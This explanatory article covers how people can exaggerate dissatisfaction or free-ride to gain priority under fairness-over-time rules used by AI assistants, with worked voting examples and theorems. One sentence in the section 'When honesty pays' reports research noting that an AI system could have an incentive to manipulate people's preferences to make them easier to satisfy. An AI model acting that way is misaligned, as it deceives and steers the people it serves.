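# Strategic exaggeration of dissatisfaction when AI systems balance stakeholders across rounds

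## What does it mean for an AI system to balance people across rounds?

Some AI systems make repeated decisions for the same group of people, such as booking a group's dinners or scheduling a team's meetings. When the members want different things, no single decision can please everyone, but the system can still treat them fairly over time by giving more weight later to those who got less of what they wanted earlier. A person can exploit this through strategic exaggeration of dissatisfaction, which means reporting that a decision was worse for them than it really was. The system has no direct way to check the report, so it gives them priority the next time. Here, a *stakeholder* is a person or group whose interests the system ought to serve, and a *round* is one decision in the sequence.

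### Five friends and a restaurant

The standard example comes from Lackner (2020), in *Perpetual Voting*. Five friends have dinner together every week. Three prefer French food and two prefer Indian. If an AI assistant books whatever the majority wants, the group eats French food every week for as long as those tastes last, and the other two never get their way. Lackner takes the fair outcome to be French food 60% of the time and Indian food 40%. Larger groups have the same problem: as *Proportional Aggregation of Preferences for Sequential Decision Making* (2023) points out, a fixed bloc of 51% that always votes alike decides 100% of the rounds. In a follow-up to Lackner's paper under the same main title, Lackner and Maly (2021) add a practical worry, which is that people who lose every time may stop taking part. (Lackner does not claim that minorities always deserve this protection, and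 makes an exception for high-stakes political decisions where some of the opinions are extreme and harmful.)

The assistant can fix this by counting how many past dinners were at a restaurant each friend approved of. One of Lackner's rules gives each friend a weight of 1/(1 + *s*), where *s* is that count, and picks the restaurant whose supporters have the greatest total weight. In week one everyone has weight 1, so French wins 3 to 2. The three French-lovers then drop to a weight of 1/2 each, and Indian wins week two 2 to 1.5. The two Indian-lovers also drop to 1/2 each, so French wins week three 1.5 to 1. Week four is a tie at 1 to 1, and whichever cuisine loses the tie-break wins week five. After five weeks the group has eaten French food three times and Indian food twice.

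The *satisfaction record* is the running tally behind those weights. It can count a person's wins, as the rule above does, or their losses, meaning the rounds whose outcome they did not approve of. Kozachinskiy, Shen and Steifer (2025), in *Optimal bounds for dissatisfaction in perpetual voting*, count losses and look for rules that keep everyone's count low. Lackner and Maly proved that a rule whose weights depend only on losses cannot always give groups their proportional share, even in the simple case where tastes never change and each person likes exactly one option. The rule above, whose weights depend only on wins, does give groups their proportional share in that case.

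### Temporal pluralism

In AI research, this idea is part of *pluralistic alignment*, the attempt to build systems that serve people with differing values. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) describes three forms of it for language models. An Overton-pluralistic model presents all the reasonable answers to a question. A steerable model can faithfully adopt a particular perspective. A distributional model gives each answer as often as some reference population would.

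None of these was designed for a group that has to share one dinner a week. Klassen, Alamdari and McIlraith (2024), in *Pluralistic Alignment Over Time*, therefore proposed *temporal pluralism*, in which the system reflects different stakeholders' values at different times. Distributional pluralism comes close, since a model that matched the five friends' tastes would choose Indian food 40% of the time on average. But Klassen and colleagues note that some periods may matter more than others and a system may have to plan ahead to satisfy someone later. Random choice is also an unreliable way to balance people over a few rounds. In Lackner's simulations of 20 people making 20 decisions, a lottery-based rule did worse on proportionality than most of the rules that kept a record of earlier rounds.

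Klassen and colleagues took their formal scheme from an earlier paper, *Remembering to Be Fair* (Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues, 2023). The scheme has three parts and scores a whole history of decisions. The symbol τ<sub>t</sub> stands for everything that has happened up to round *t*.

- The status function *U*(τ<sub>t</sub>) returns one number per stakeholder, for how good the history has been for that stakeholder so far.
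- The filter *B*(τ<sub>t</sub>) returns 1 at the moments when an evaluation should take place and 0 at all others.
- The aggregation function *W* takes the status numbers from all the moments the filter picks and turns them into a single score.

Alamdari and colleagues give an example of why the filter matters. Suppose two countries are each to receive 40,000 vaccine doses over four months. One plan sends 20,000 a month to country A for two months, then does the same for country B. Another sends each country 10,000 every month. The final totals are identical, so the plans differ under a monthly evaluation but not under one made only at the end.

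For the five friends, Klassen and colleagues define each friend's status as the number of dinners so far at a restaurant of the type that friend prefers. They check these counts after every ten restaurants and combine them using *Nash welfare*, the product of everyone's numbers. If *u*<sub>ij</sub> is the count for friend *j* at check *i*, the score is the product of *u*<sub>ij</sub> over all checks and all friends.

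The table shows how this formula works for Lackner's three French-lovers and two Indian-lovers. It gives the position at the first check under three ways of dividing ten dinners, along with the results of two simpler rules. The utilitarian rule maximises total satisfaction, and the egalitarian rule does as much as possible for the least satisfied person.

| French / Indian dinners | Total satisfaction | Least satisfied friend | Nash product |
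|---|---|---|---|
| 10 / 0 | 30 | 0 | 0 |
| 6 / 4 | 26 | 4 | 3,456 |
| 5 / 5 | 25 | 5 | 3,125 |

Under the utilitarian rule, the majority still wins every time. The egalitarian rule splits the dinners evenly, even though one side has more people. The product is highest when the larger side gets six dinners and the smaller side gets four, the division Lackner called fair.

The score also depends on timing. Suppose that after twenty dinners the group has eaten French food twelve times and Indian food eight times. If the first ten dinners were split six to four, the two checks together give a score of about 382 million. If the first ten were split nine to one and the assistant made up for it afterwards, the score is about 81 million. Checking after every dinner would be too often, because two or three friends have a count of zero after the first one, which makes the whole product zero whatever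 the assistant does next.

All of this evaluates rounds that have already happened. To score well, an assistant has to remember how each person has fared, and a dishonest stakeholder would want to corrupt that memory.

### What the system receives

The status function takes in events and returns how good they were for each person. For the mathematics, Alamdari and colleagues can assume that each stakeholder has a reward function, a formula that assigns a value to every event. A real assistant has no such formula for the friends and must rely on what they typed.

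*AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues, 2026) models an AI system under collective control as *f*(*X*, *P*<sub>1</sub>, …, *P*<sub>n</sub>) = *Y*, where *X* is the request, *Y* is the output, and each *P* is one stakeholder's *stated* preferences. The formula does not require stated preferences to match real ones.

Stakeholders can tell such a system at least three different things, and each leaves a different opening for dishonesty.

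The friends can report which options they like, and Lackner's rules use only these approvals. The rules count a friend as satisfied if the winning restaurant was on that friend's list, regardless of how the dinner went. A friend who likes the French restaurant and is sure it will win can therefore leave it off the list, enjoy the dinner, and still be recorded as unsatisfied. This is free-riding, a problem Lackner identified but left to later work to solve.

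They can also report how strongly they feel, say on a scale from 0 to 10. Bachmann and colleagues want fairness over time to account for this intensity, giving priority on a decision to the people it affects especially badly or well. But if a friend reports a 9 for tonight, only that friend knows whether the number is accurate.

Finally, people can report how they feel about past outcomes, by rating the meal afterward or sending a complaint. Recommender systems for groups often collect numerical ratings and short written critiques, according to *Towards LLM-Enhanced Group Recommender Systems* (2025). Alamdari and colleagues mention a person's envy as a possible status measure. The system has to infer from approvals who was satisfied, but it can record a complaint directly.

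A designer who writes down a rule knows which of these reports it uses, but when a large language model does the balancing from a group chat, nobody may know. Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents*, observe that developers train such models as if each conversation had a single user, with no explicit method for settling conflicts between several. They suspect that the models may favour assertive wording instead. They tested 26 models and found that the models followed instructions much less well when users' requests conflicted. But the tests fixed in advance whose request should win, so they do not show whether a forceful complaint gets extra weight. *Who Chooses How Preferences Are Aggregated* (2026) found that models' group recommendations were consistent with different rules for combining preferences, depending on the model and the preferences involved.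 Friends who rely on such an assistant may have little idea how a complaint will affect its recommendations, which could discourage calculated exaggeration or encourage everyone to complain.

### Four reasons for a bad review

Suppose one of the friends writes that Tuesday's dinner was miserable. If the complaint is true, a system that balances people over time should take it into account. *Exaggerated dissatisfaction* is when the friend found the dinner tolerable but calls it miserable to get more say next week.

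Or the friend may have been careless, and tapped one star without thinking. Methods that learn from human judgments generally allow for this. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of a model's outputs, and their answers serve to fit a reward model, which gives any output a score. Training then adjusts the original model so that its outputs score highly. Freedman (2026), in *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment*, describes the usual assumption about mistakes. If *R*(*i*) is the true value of output *i*, a person prefers *i* to *j* with probability

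e<sup>βR(i)</sup> / (e<sup>βR(i)</sup> + e<sup>βR(j)</sup>),

where β measures how reliable the person is. Errors are then most common when the two outputs are nearly equal in value. Mistakes like these fall on both sides, and with enough comparisons they mostly wash out. Exaggeration pushes in the same direction every time, so collecting more of it does not help.

The last possibility is sabotage. A saboteur wants to spoil the system or hurt someone else and may not care where the group eats, whereas an exaggerator needs the others to keep using the assistant, because getting priority is worth nothing once they abandon it. Either could write the same false review, so its wording alone isn't enough to tell them apart.

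### When honesty pays

Economists call a rule *strategyproof* if no one can ever do better by misreporting, whatever the others report. In symbols, let *f* be the rule, *p* a person's true preferences, *p*′ any false version, *q* everybody else's reports, and *u* the person's real satisfaction with the outcome. Then *u*(*f*(*p*, *q*)) must be at least *u*(*f*(*p*′, *q*)) for every *p*, *p*′ and *q*. *Incentive compatible* is a broader term, which the economist Leonid Hurwicz introduced in 1972, according to the Nobel Prize website (2018). It covers strategyproof rules and also rules under which honesty is in each person's interest only as long as the others are honest. This weaker guarantee is easier to obtain but less reassuring in a group that already suspects one of its members. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) stresses that someone who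 distorts a system in their own favour harms everyone else.

A small vote shows how ordinary voting rules can reward exaggeration. Three friends each rank four cuisines, which receive 3, 2, 1 and 0 points in order. Alice's true ranking is French, Indian, Thai, Greek. Bob and Carol both prefer Thai, Indian, Greek, French. If all three are honest, Thai beats Indian by 7 points to 6. Alice prefers Indian to Thai, so she can benefit by pretending to dislike Thai more than she does. If she submits Indian, French, Greek, Thai, then Indian wins by 7 points to 6.

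Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite proved independently in the 1970s that this problem extends beyond the points system. Their theorem covers rules that use everyone's rankings to pick exactly one winner without using chance. If at least three options can win and people may hold any ranking, the rule is either a dictatorship, where the same person's favourite always wins, or open to manipulation by someone in some situation. The three-winner condition is mild. The lecture notes *Gibbard Satterthwaite theorem* (2026) use *unanimity*, which requires that an option everyone ranks first wins, and any rule that meets this requirement lets every option win sometimes. Asking for scores instead of rankings does not avoid the problem, because a more general theorem of Gibbard's covers scores as well.

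Whether a rule is strategyproof depends on the conditions. Majority voting is strategyproof when there are only two options. So is choosing the median of people's stated ideals when the options lie along a line, such as price, and everyone likes an option less the further it is from their ideal.

Two restaurants over two weeks already make four possible sequences of dinners, so a rule is no longer automatically exempt from the theorem for having only two outcomes. But if people's enjoyment simply adds up from week to week, they cannot hold every conceivable ranking of those sequences, so the theorem does not automatically apply either. Majority voting with no memory is one rule to which it does not apply. If the choice each week is between one French and one Indian restaurant, and nobody's vote reacts to earlier weeks, none of the five friends ever gains by voting against their own taste.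 The rule is therefore strategyproof, and it has no dictator. However, the two friends who prefer Indian food never get it.

Klassen and colleagues do not analyse whether stakeholders would report honestly under temporal pluralism. They discuss only the AI system's incentives, noting that it could have a reason to manipulate what people want because less diverse preferences are easier to satisfy. Several literatures help explain the stakeholders' incentives, but none fits exactly. Lackner's line of work studies rules that keep a record of voters' satisfaction, but the voters submit only approvals and do not report how satisfied they were with earlier rounds. Work on RLHF considers that people might manipulate the feedback they give, and *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) adapts the definition of strategyproofness to them. But the feedback there trains a single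 model, and no one gets priority for having lost an earlier round.

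## How can pretending to be dissatisfied win a later round, and when does it backfire?

A made-up example shows how much a person can gain by exaggerating their dissatisfaction. Dana and Eli share an assistant and want opposite things in every round. After each round, both report how dissatisfied they are, and the assistant adds each report to that person's tally. Whoever has the higher tally gets their way in the next round. A real loss adds 1 to a tally. A win adds nothing if reported honestly, or some number *e* between 0 and 1 if the winner lies.

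When both are honest, they take turns. Now suppose Eli stays honest while Dana reports 0.6 after every win. If Dana wins ties, the first seven rounds go like this:

| Round | Winner | Dana's tally afterwards | Eli's tally afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Dana | 0.6 | 1 |
| 2 | Eli | 1.6 | 1 |
| 3 | Dana | 2.2 | 2 |
| 4 | Dana | 2.8 | 3 |
| 5 | Eli | 3.8 | 3 |
| 6 | Dana | 4.4 | 4 |
| 7 | Dana | 5 | 5 |

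The tallies are level again after round seven, so the cycle starts over. Dana wins five of every seven rounds, and Eli's share drops from half to two in seven.

The same calculation works for any *e* below 1. Let *p* be Dana's long-run share of wins. In an average round, Dana's tally grows by *pe* + (1 − *p*), and Eli's grows by *p*, because Eli loses whenever Dana wins. The person with the lower tally loses the round and catches up, so the tallies can't drift far apart and must grow at the same average rate. Setting *pe* + 1 − *p* = *p* gives *p* = 1/(2 − *e*). Honest reporting (*e* = 0) gives 1/2, *e* = 0.6 gives 5/7, and *e* = 0.9 gives 10/11.

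Eli's obvious reply is to exaggerate too. If Eli reports *e*′ after a win, Dana's share becomes (1 − *e*′) / ((1 − *e*) + (1 − *e*′)). When both use 0.6, each wins half the rounds again. But if Dana moves up to 0.8 while Eli stays at 0.6, Dana wins two-thirds of them, so Eli has a reason to go higher. As long as both numbers are below 1, each person gains by raising their own. Once both reach 1, a win adds as much as a loss and the gap between the tallies never changes. Whoever is ahead then wins every later round, so the assistant is no fairer than one with no memory.

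Exaggerating is unusually easy for Dana. The two of them disagree in every round, so extra priority is always useful, and the false report comes after the round, when it can't change that round's result. Under the voting rules researchers have studied, people submit only votes, so a person who wants to look dissatisfied has to vote against something they like.

### Voting against a safe winner

*Free-Riding in Multi-Issue Decisions* (Lackner, Maly and Nardi, 2023) studies free-riding in detail. A voter free-rides by falsely opposing an option that wins anyway. A poster by Lackner and colleagues gives the example of a committee planning a party. Everyone likes the Nice Pub, but nobody agrees on the date. If one member pretends to oppose the pub, it still wins, and that member gets extra weight in choosing the date as compensation for a loss they didn't suffer.

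How much extra weight depends on the rule. Most of the rules in Lackner's original paper are *weighted approval methods*, which work as follows:

1. Every voter starts with a weight of 1.
2. In each round, voters name the options they approve of.
3. An option's score is the total weight of the voters who named it, and the highest score wins. A fixed order settles ties.
4. The weights then change. A voter who named the winner keeps the same weight or loses some, and a voter who didn't name it keeps the same weight or gains some.

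Lackner and Maly call a method *win-based* if only winning changes a voter's weight, and *loss-based* if only losing does. The restaurant rule with weights of 1/(1 + *s*) is win-based. In Perpetual Reset, another of Lackner's rules, wins and losses both change a voter's weight. Each loss adds 1 to it, and a win resets it to 1.

A small version of an election that Lackner and colleagues use in one of their proofs shows free-riding under the restaurant rule. Four friends all like the same French restaurant in week one. In week two, two of them want Indian food and two want French, and ties go to French. If everyone is honest, all four weights fall to 1/2 after the first dinner, so week two is a 1 to 1 tie and French wins. Suppose instead that one of the two who want Indian food in week two leaves the French restaurant off the list in week one. It still wins with three supporters, but the liar's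 weight stays at 1 while the others drop to 1/2. Indian then wins week two by 1.5 to 1, and the liar enjoys both dinners instead of only the first.

Lackner and Maly argue that under a good rule, unanimous decisions shouldn't affect anyone's weight, because otherwise someone could influence important decisions by adding uncontroversial ones to the agenda. Loss-based methods meet this condition automatically, since nobody loses a unanimous vote. But the condition doesn't prevent free-riding, because a single false vote makes a unanimous round look contested. If every loss adds 1 to a voter's weight, the liar enters week two with a weight of 2 against everyone else's 1, and Indian wins by 3 to 2.

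The more a rule reduces winners' influence in later rounds, the more a voter gains by hiding a win. *Online Temporal Voting* (Borodin and Lueger, 2026) describes a weighted approval method called GreedyJR, which cuts a voter's weight to 0 after a single win. In its example, voters 1, 2 and 3 share a favourite in round one, and it wins. In round two, voter 3 wants the same thing as voter 4, while voter 5 wants something else. If everyone votes honestly, only voters 4 and 5 have any weight left in round two, and voter 5 wins the tie-break. If voter 3 falsely names another option in round one, the shared favourite still wins with two votes, but voter 3 keeps their weight and can join voter 4 to outvote voter 5 in round two.

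### The Method of Equal Shares

A rule can also keep its record in the form of a budget. The Method of Equal Shares does this automatically, so voters never decide how much to spend. *Proportional Aggregation of Preferences for Sequential Decision Making* classes it as semi-online, which means that it has to know in advance how many rounds there will be, but not what people will want in them. With *n* voters and *T* rounds, it works like this:

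1. Each voter starts with a budget of 1, and every decision costs *n*/*T*. The group's combined budget is exactly enough for all the rounds.
2. The supporters of an option split its price equally. Anyone who can't afford an equal share pays whatever they have left, and the other supporters make up the difference.
3. The winner is the option whose supporters would have the smallest maximum payment. Those supporters pay, and nobody else does.
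4. If no option has supporters who can cover the price, the method stops.

Borodin and Lueger show how to manipulate it in an example with three voters and four rounds, so each decision costs 3/4. In the first three rounds, everyone wants option A. In round four, voter 1 wants A, voter 2 wants B and voter 3 wants C.

If all three are honest, each gets their way in the first three rounds, paying 1/4 each time, and has 1/4 left. Nobody can afford 3/4 alone in round four, so the method stops without choosing anything.

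Now suppose voter 3 pretends to want B in rounds two and three.

| Round | Votes (1, 2, 3) | Winner | Budgets left (1, 2, 3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A, A, A | A | 3/4, 3/4, 3/4 |
| 2 | A, A, B (false) | A | 3/8, 3/8, 3/4 |
| 3 | A, A, B (false) | A | 0, 0, 3/4 |
| 4 | A, B, C | C | 0, 0, 0 |

Voters 1 and 2 pay for A by themselves in rounds two and three, at 3/8 each time. Voter 3 enjoys A for free and still has 3/4 in round four, exactly enough to buy C. The lie raises voter 3's satisfaction from 3 to 4. (The paper's own table lists 3/16 for voters 1 and 2 after round three. The correct figure is 0, but the result stands either way, because voter 3 can pay for C alone.)

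In this example, voters 1 and 2 get their way three times whether or not voter 3 lies, although the lie makes them spend 1 each instead of 3/4. They lose no rounds because Borodin and Lueger assume that the method stops when nobody can pay. A real group would probably want a tie-break or some other way to settle the last round. If the tie-break favoured voter 1, voter 3's lie would take that round from voter 1, but if it favoured voter 3, the lie would gain nothing.

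Voter 3 also has to lie the right number of times. Extending the arithmetic to every possible number of false votes for B in the first three rounds gives these results:

| False votes | Rounds voter 3 actually likes |
|---|---|
| 0 | 3 |
| 1 | 3 |
| 2 | 4 |
| 3 | 2 |

Lying once saves voter 3 too little, leaving only 1/2 for the last round. Lying three times is worse than not lying at all. After paying for A alone twice, voters 1 and 2 have only 1/4 each, too little to pay for it a third time. The method then takes 3/4 of voter 3's untouched budget and spends it on B, which voter 3 never wanted. In round four, nobody can afford anything.

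### Which rules reward free-riding?

Lackner and colleagues searched two large families of rules for ones that avoid the problem. Both families measure a voter's satisfaction by the number of rounds that went the voter's way, but they add up different voters' satisfaction in different ways.

*Thiele rules*, which date back to an 1895 proposal by Thorvald Thiele, use a list of numbers *f*(1), *f*(2), *f*(3) and so on that starts above zero and never rises. A voter's first win adds *f*(1) to the score, their second adds *f*(2), and so on, and the rule selects the outcomes with the highest total. If every number is 1, this is the utilitarian rule. If *f*(*i*) = 1/*i*, it is *proportional approval voting*, in which a voter's second win counts half as much as their first.

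*Ordered-weighted-average rules* rank the voters from least to most satisfied and give each position a weight. If *s*<sub>1</sub> is the lowest satisfaction and *s*<sub>n</sub> the highest, the score is α<sub>1</sub>*s*<sub>1</sub> + α<sub>2</sub>*s*<sub>2</sub> + … + α<sub>n</sub>*s*<sub>n</sub>. Equal weights give the utilitarian rule, and putting all the weight on *s*<sub>1</sub> gives the egalitarian rule. *Leximin* refines the egalitarian rule by breaking ties in the lowest satisfaction with the second lowest, then the third, and so on. With *k* rounds and *n* voters, the weights 1, 1/(*kn*), 1/(*kn*)<sup>2</sup>, … produce leximin, because each weight is so small that gains at later positions cannot make up for one round lost at an earlier position.

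Lackner and colleagues illustrate the differences with 100 voters and four rounds. In every round, 66 voters want *a*, 33 want *b* and one wants *c*.

| Rule | Winners of the four rounds, in some order |
|---|---|
| Utilitarian | *a*, *a*, *a*, *a* |
| Proportional approval voting | *a*, *a*, *a*, *b* |
| Leximin | *a*, *a*, *b*, *c* |
| Egalitarian | anything with at least one each of *a*, *b* and *c* |

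Either kind of rule can work globally or sequentially. A global rule collects everyone's votes on all the rounds and then picks the best combination of winners. A sequential rule settles one round at a time, choosing the option that gives the best score so far. The restaurant rule is sequential proportional approval voting. It gives a friend with *s* wins a weight of 1/(*s* + 1), which is how much another win for that friend would add to the score.

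Voters can provably manipulate every rule in both families by free-riding, except the utilitarian rule. This holds for both the global and the sequential version of each rule. The proof for Thiele rules generalises the example of the four friends' dinners. If the numbers in the list are not all equal, they drop at some point. A series of unanimous rounds brings everyone past that point except a voter who has hidden one win. The next round is tied, and that voter's vote breaks the tie because it counts for more.

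For ordered weighted averages, the simplest case has two people who agree in round one and disagree in round two. With honest votes, one of them ends up with two wins and the other with one, and a tie-break decides which. Suppose the person who would lose the tie-break pretends to oppose the shared favourite, and it wins anyway. On the record, giving the liar round two would leave them with one win each, while giving it to the other person would make it two wins to none. Both outcomes have the same total, so a rule that gives the worse-off person more weight prefers one each. (This is also what the proof needs: the least satisfied position has to count for more than the most satisfied one, as it would in any rule of this family designed to help people who are losing.)

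The utilitarian rule prevents free-riding because it doesn't use a record of earlier rounds. It maximises total approvals across all rounds, which means picking the most popular option in each round separately. A false vote in one round can't change the result of another, so a free-rider gains nothing. But ignoring earlier rounds also means giving up temporal pluralism, since a fixed majority wins every round.

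The abstract of the journal version by Lackner and colleagues adds that "even weak fairness considerations enable free-riding", but it describes the tactic as often possible, while the 2023 version described it as largely unavoidable. Some rules lie outside both families, and the 2023 paper left open what happens under those based on the work of the Swedish mathematician Lars Edvard Phragmén. Borodin and Lueger have since answered this for one of them, Perpetual Phragmén. In each round, this rule divides a load of 1 among the winner's supporters, and it favours people who have carried little. Suppose three voters agree in round one and want three different things in round two. If all are honest, each carries 1/3, and a tie-break settles round two. Now suppose a voter who would lose that tie-break pretends to oppose the shared favourite in round one. The favourite still wins, but the other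 two voters carry 1/2 each and the liar carries nothing, so the liar wins round two.

### When does the lie hurt the liar?

Under a sequential rule, a voter can get extra priority at the wrong time. Lackner and colleagues show this with the sequential egalitarian rule, which picks the option that does the most for whoever is currently worst off. Their example has five voters and five rounds, and ties go to *a*. The last two columns show in how many rounds each voter truly likes the outcome when voter 1 is honest, and when voter 1 pretends to want *b* in round two.

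| Voter | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 5 | Voter 1 honest | Voter 1 lies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | *b* | *a* | *b* | *b* | *b* | 3 | 2 |
| 2 | *b* | *a* | *a* | *b* | *a* | 3 | 2 |
| 3 | *b* | *a* | *a* | *c* | *b* | 3 | 1 |
| 4 | *a* | *a* | *b* | *a* | *b* | 3 | 4 |
| 5 | *a* | *a* | *b* | *a* | *b* | 3 | 4 |

With honest votes, the winners are *a*, *a*, *a*, *b*, *b*. Voter 1 loses round three and is then the only person with just one win, so the rule has to give voter 1 round four. That brings voter 1 level with most of the others, and choosing *b* in round five can raise everyone to three wins.

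At first, the lie in round two works as voter 1 hoped. Option *a* still wins, but the record shows voter 1 with no wins, so the rule chooses *b* in round three. Voters 1, 2 and 3 now have one recorded win each and want different things in round four. No option can help all three, so the tie-break picks *a*, and the same happens in round five. Voter 1 has brought one win forward and lost two later ones. The lie also hurts voters 2 and 3, while the two people who had the most wins when voter 1 lied end up with even more.

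The example relies heavily on tie-breaks, because the egalitarian rule depends only on the lowest number. But Lackner and colleagues prove that free-riding can backfire under every sequential Thiele rule except the utilitarian one, and under a large class of sequential ordered-weighted-average rules that includes leximin.

When leximin decides all the rounds together, free-riding can help the liar but never hurt them. The lie lowers the voter's recorded satisfaction by one in every combination of winners that keeps the safe option. Because leximin gives priority to the lowest satisfaction scores, this change counts most heavily against the combinations that were already worst for the liar. The lie therefore can't make leximin choose a combination that is worse for the liar than the honest result. Lackner and colleagues leave open whether this holds for other rules that decide all rounds together.

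This makes global leximin more tempting to manipulate, but few groups that meet every week could use it, because it needs everyone's votes on every round in advance. It would suit an assistant that plans a month of meetings at once. An assistant that books dinner every Tuesday needs a sequential rule, because it has to choose the restaurant before it knows what people will want next week.

A lie can also hurt people who share the liar's preferences. Borodin and Lueger point out that a rule's guarantees to a group depend on the votes its members declare. Suppose four people out of ten agree in all of 20 rounds. A rule that is proportional over time guarantees that they get their way in at least eight rounds. If one of the four keeps voting falsely, only three may appear to agree, and the guarantee falls to six.

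### How often does it backfire?

Lackner and colleagues ran simulations to estimate the odds. They placed 20 voters at random points in a square and kept them there for 20 rounds. Each round had four new candidates, also at random points. A voter approved of the nearest candidate and of any other that was at most 20% further away. The researchers generated 1,000 such elections and, for every voter and every round, checked what would happen if that voter free-rode in that round only.

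A lie is successful if it raises the liar's true satisfaction over the whole election, and harmful if it lowers it. A voter's *risk* is the number of rounds in which free-riding would be harmful, divided by the number in which it would be either harmful or successful. The average risk was 3.7% for sequential proportional approval voting and 17.2% for sequential leximin.

Lackner and colleagues call the risk of a lie backfiring considerable and suggest that it could make free-riding less tempting. That is plausible for leximin, where about one in six of the lies that change the liar's result make it worse, but much less convincing for proportional approval voting, where about one in 27 do. If a successful lie gains one round and a harmful one loses one, a hundred such lies bring a net gain of roughly 93 rounds under proportional approval voting and 66 under leximin. This is only a rough guide,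 because the published risk is an average over voters and the size of the gains and losses may vary. Still, someone who cared only about their own results would have reason to lie under either rule.

The simulations also covered rules between these and the utilitarian one. The further a rule was from the utilitarian rule, the more voters could free-ride successfully, and the more could harm themselves by trying. Both become less common with more voters, because one person's vote then rarely decides anything, and more common with more rounds, because a change in the record has longer to take effect.

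The measure leaves out repeated lying and misjudgement, both of which matter in practice. The simulations never tested more than one lie at a time, although the Method of Equal Shares example shows that the number of lies can matter as much as the decision to lie. By definition, a voter free-rides only if the option they pretend not to support still wins, so the risk figures cover only lies about winners that really were safe. A voter who guesses wrong can lose the round itself. In the group with three French-lovers and two Indian-lovers, a French-lover who leaves French off the list in week one turns a win into a 2–2 tie. The true risk for a voter who can't see the other ballots is therefore higher than 3.7% or 17.2%, though nobody has measured by how much.

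A person who complains after the dinner doesn't face that danger, since the complaint can't change where the group ate, but bad timing can still hurt them. If voter 1 in the five-round example voted honestly in round two and then persuaded the system to record the result as a loss, the record would be the same as before, and voter 1 would still fall from three wins to two.

### Is the calculation too hard to bother with?

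Lackner and colleagues give a second reason to worry less about free-riding, which is that a would-be free-rider often can't work out whether it will benefit them. They prove that several of the calculations are *NP-hard*, meaning they are at least as hard as a large family of problems that nobody knows how to solve quickly in every case.

Under global rules, a would-be manipulator may struggle even to predict which option will win a given round. This problem is NP-hard for every Thiele rule except the utilitarian one and for a wide range of ordered weighted averages. Learning the winner from a polling agency doesn't help much, because for most of these rules it is still hard to tell whether that option would win without one of its supporters.

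Sequential rules are easy to run, so anyone who knows the votes can find the winner of each round, but planning ahead is hard. For sequential proportional approval voting and the sequential egalitarian rule, among others, it is NP-complete to decide whether a voter can gain by free-riding. (NP-complete problems are NP-hard problems whose proposed solutions are easy to check.) The proofs construct elections in which the voter's choice at each opportunity to lie sets one variable in a logic puzzle to true or false, and the voter gains only by solving the whole puzzle.

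These hardness results have little bearing on a group of friends. They describe how the work grows in the worst cases as the number of voters and rounds increases, and the elections in the proofs are unlike anything a dinner group would produce. Someone deciding which of ten dinners to lie about, with one possible false vote for each, has 1,024 combinations to try. For 20 dinners there are about a million, which a laptop can still handle. A free-rider also doesn't need the best plan, only one that works. Lackner and colleagues themselves note that the effect of any particular lie is easy to compute under a sequential rule. Their simulations relied on this to go through 400,000 voter-round pairs for each rule.

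They also concede that hardness "cannot be seen as an unbreakable defense against manipulation", because modern solver programs handle many large NP-hard problems well in practice. They answer that free-riding appeals to people because it is simple, and that anyone who can solve hard problems has no reason to limit themselves to it. That may be right, but a capable manipulator would then look for even better lies, so the system is no safer.

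Uncertainty about future votes deters lying more than the difficulty of the computation does, because no solver can supply votes that people haven't cast yet. Predicting the full effect of a lie requires everyone's preferences in all the later rounds, and in most groups nobody knows them. This protects a group less when its members are predictable. Five friends whose tastes never change can predict next month's votes almost exactly, while a lie is more of a gamble in a committee that faces a new kind of question every week. Even then, the odds in the simulations favour the liar. The liar does need to know whether the current winner is safe, but that is often obvious in a group that talks before it votes. Borodin and Lueger also show that under weighted approval methods no one can gain from a lie in the round in which they tell it, so a person who cares mainly about the current round has no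 reason to lie.

Lackner and colleagues add that members of a small group may be deterred from pretending because the others could notice. If someone has praised the Nice Pub for years and then votes against it just before the group picks a date, the rest of the committee may suspect that the vote is insincere. This deterrent only works if members can see each other's votes. An assistant that collects everyone's reports in private would hide the evidence from the people best placed to recognise it.

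## Can a rule be fair over time and still proof against exaggeration?

Under the utilitarian rule, no one can gain by lying, whether by free-riding or in any other way. Elkind, Neoh and Teh (2024) proved this in *Temporal Elections* for the version that picks the most-approved option in each round and breaks ties in a fixed order. Since each round is decided separately, a liar can only take support away from an option they like or add support to one they don't, and neither helps them.

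This guarantee holds only when one person lies alone. *Not in My Backyard! Temporal Voting Over Public Chores* (2025), by the same three researchers, studies votes against options and shows that several people can gain by lying together. Suppose two of five people always want the same thing, while the other three all want different things. If everyone votes honestly, the pair wins every round with two votes. If the other three instead vote together, backing each person's choice in turn, each of them gets their way in one round out of three instead of never.

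A group that wants to look after a permanent minority needs a different rule anyway, and most of the theorems about those are negative.

### Helping the worst-off person

No deterministic rule (one that doesn't use chance) can always choose an egalitarian outcome and be strategyproof. The proof by Elkind and colleagues uses only three voters and two rounds. Suppose Ana, Ben and Cleo plan two dinners in advance. All three want French food in week one. In week two, Ana wants Thai, Ben wants Indian and Cleo wants Greek.

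If everyone is honest, an egalitarian rule has to choose French in week one, since any other choice leaves someone with nothing. It can then please only one of them in week two, say Ben. Ana can do better by claiming to want sushi in week one. French followed by Thai is then the only plan that appears to give everyone a dinner they like, so the rule has to choose it, and Ana enjoys both dinners. A different tie-break only changes who has a reason to lie. Randomising doesn't solve the problem either. *Not in My Backyard!* extends its version of the result to rules that use chance but always choose an egalitarian outcome.

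Ana's lie works because Ana knows what the others want. Elkind and colleagues therefore consider a much weaker requirement called *non-obvious manipulability*. A rule meets it if no lie improves the worst result a voter could face or the best result they could hope for, taken over everything the others might report. In the notation used earlier for strategyproofness, for every *p* and *p*′,

min<sub>q</sub> *u*(*f*(*p*, *q*)) ≥ min<sub>q</sub> *u*(*f*(*p*′, *q*)) and max<sub>q</sub> *u*(*f*(*p*, *q*)) ≥ max<sub>q</sub> *u*(*f*(*p*′, *q*)).

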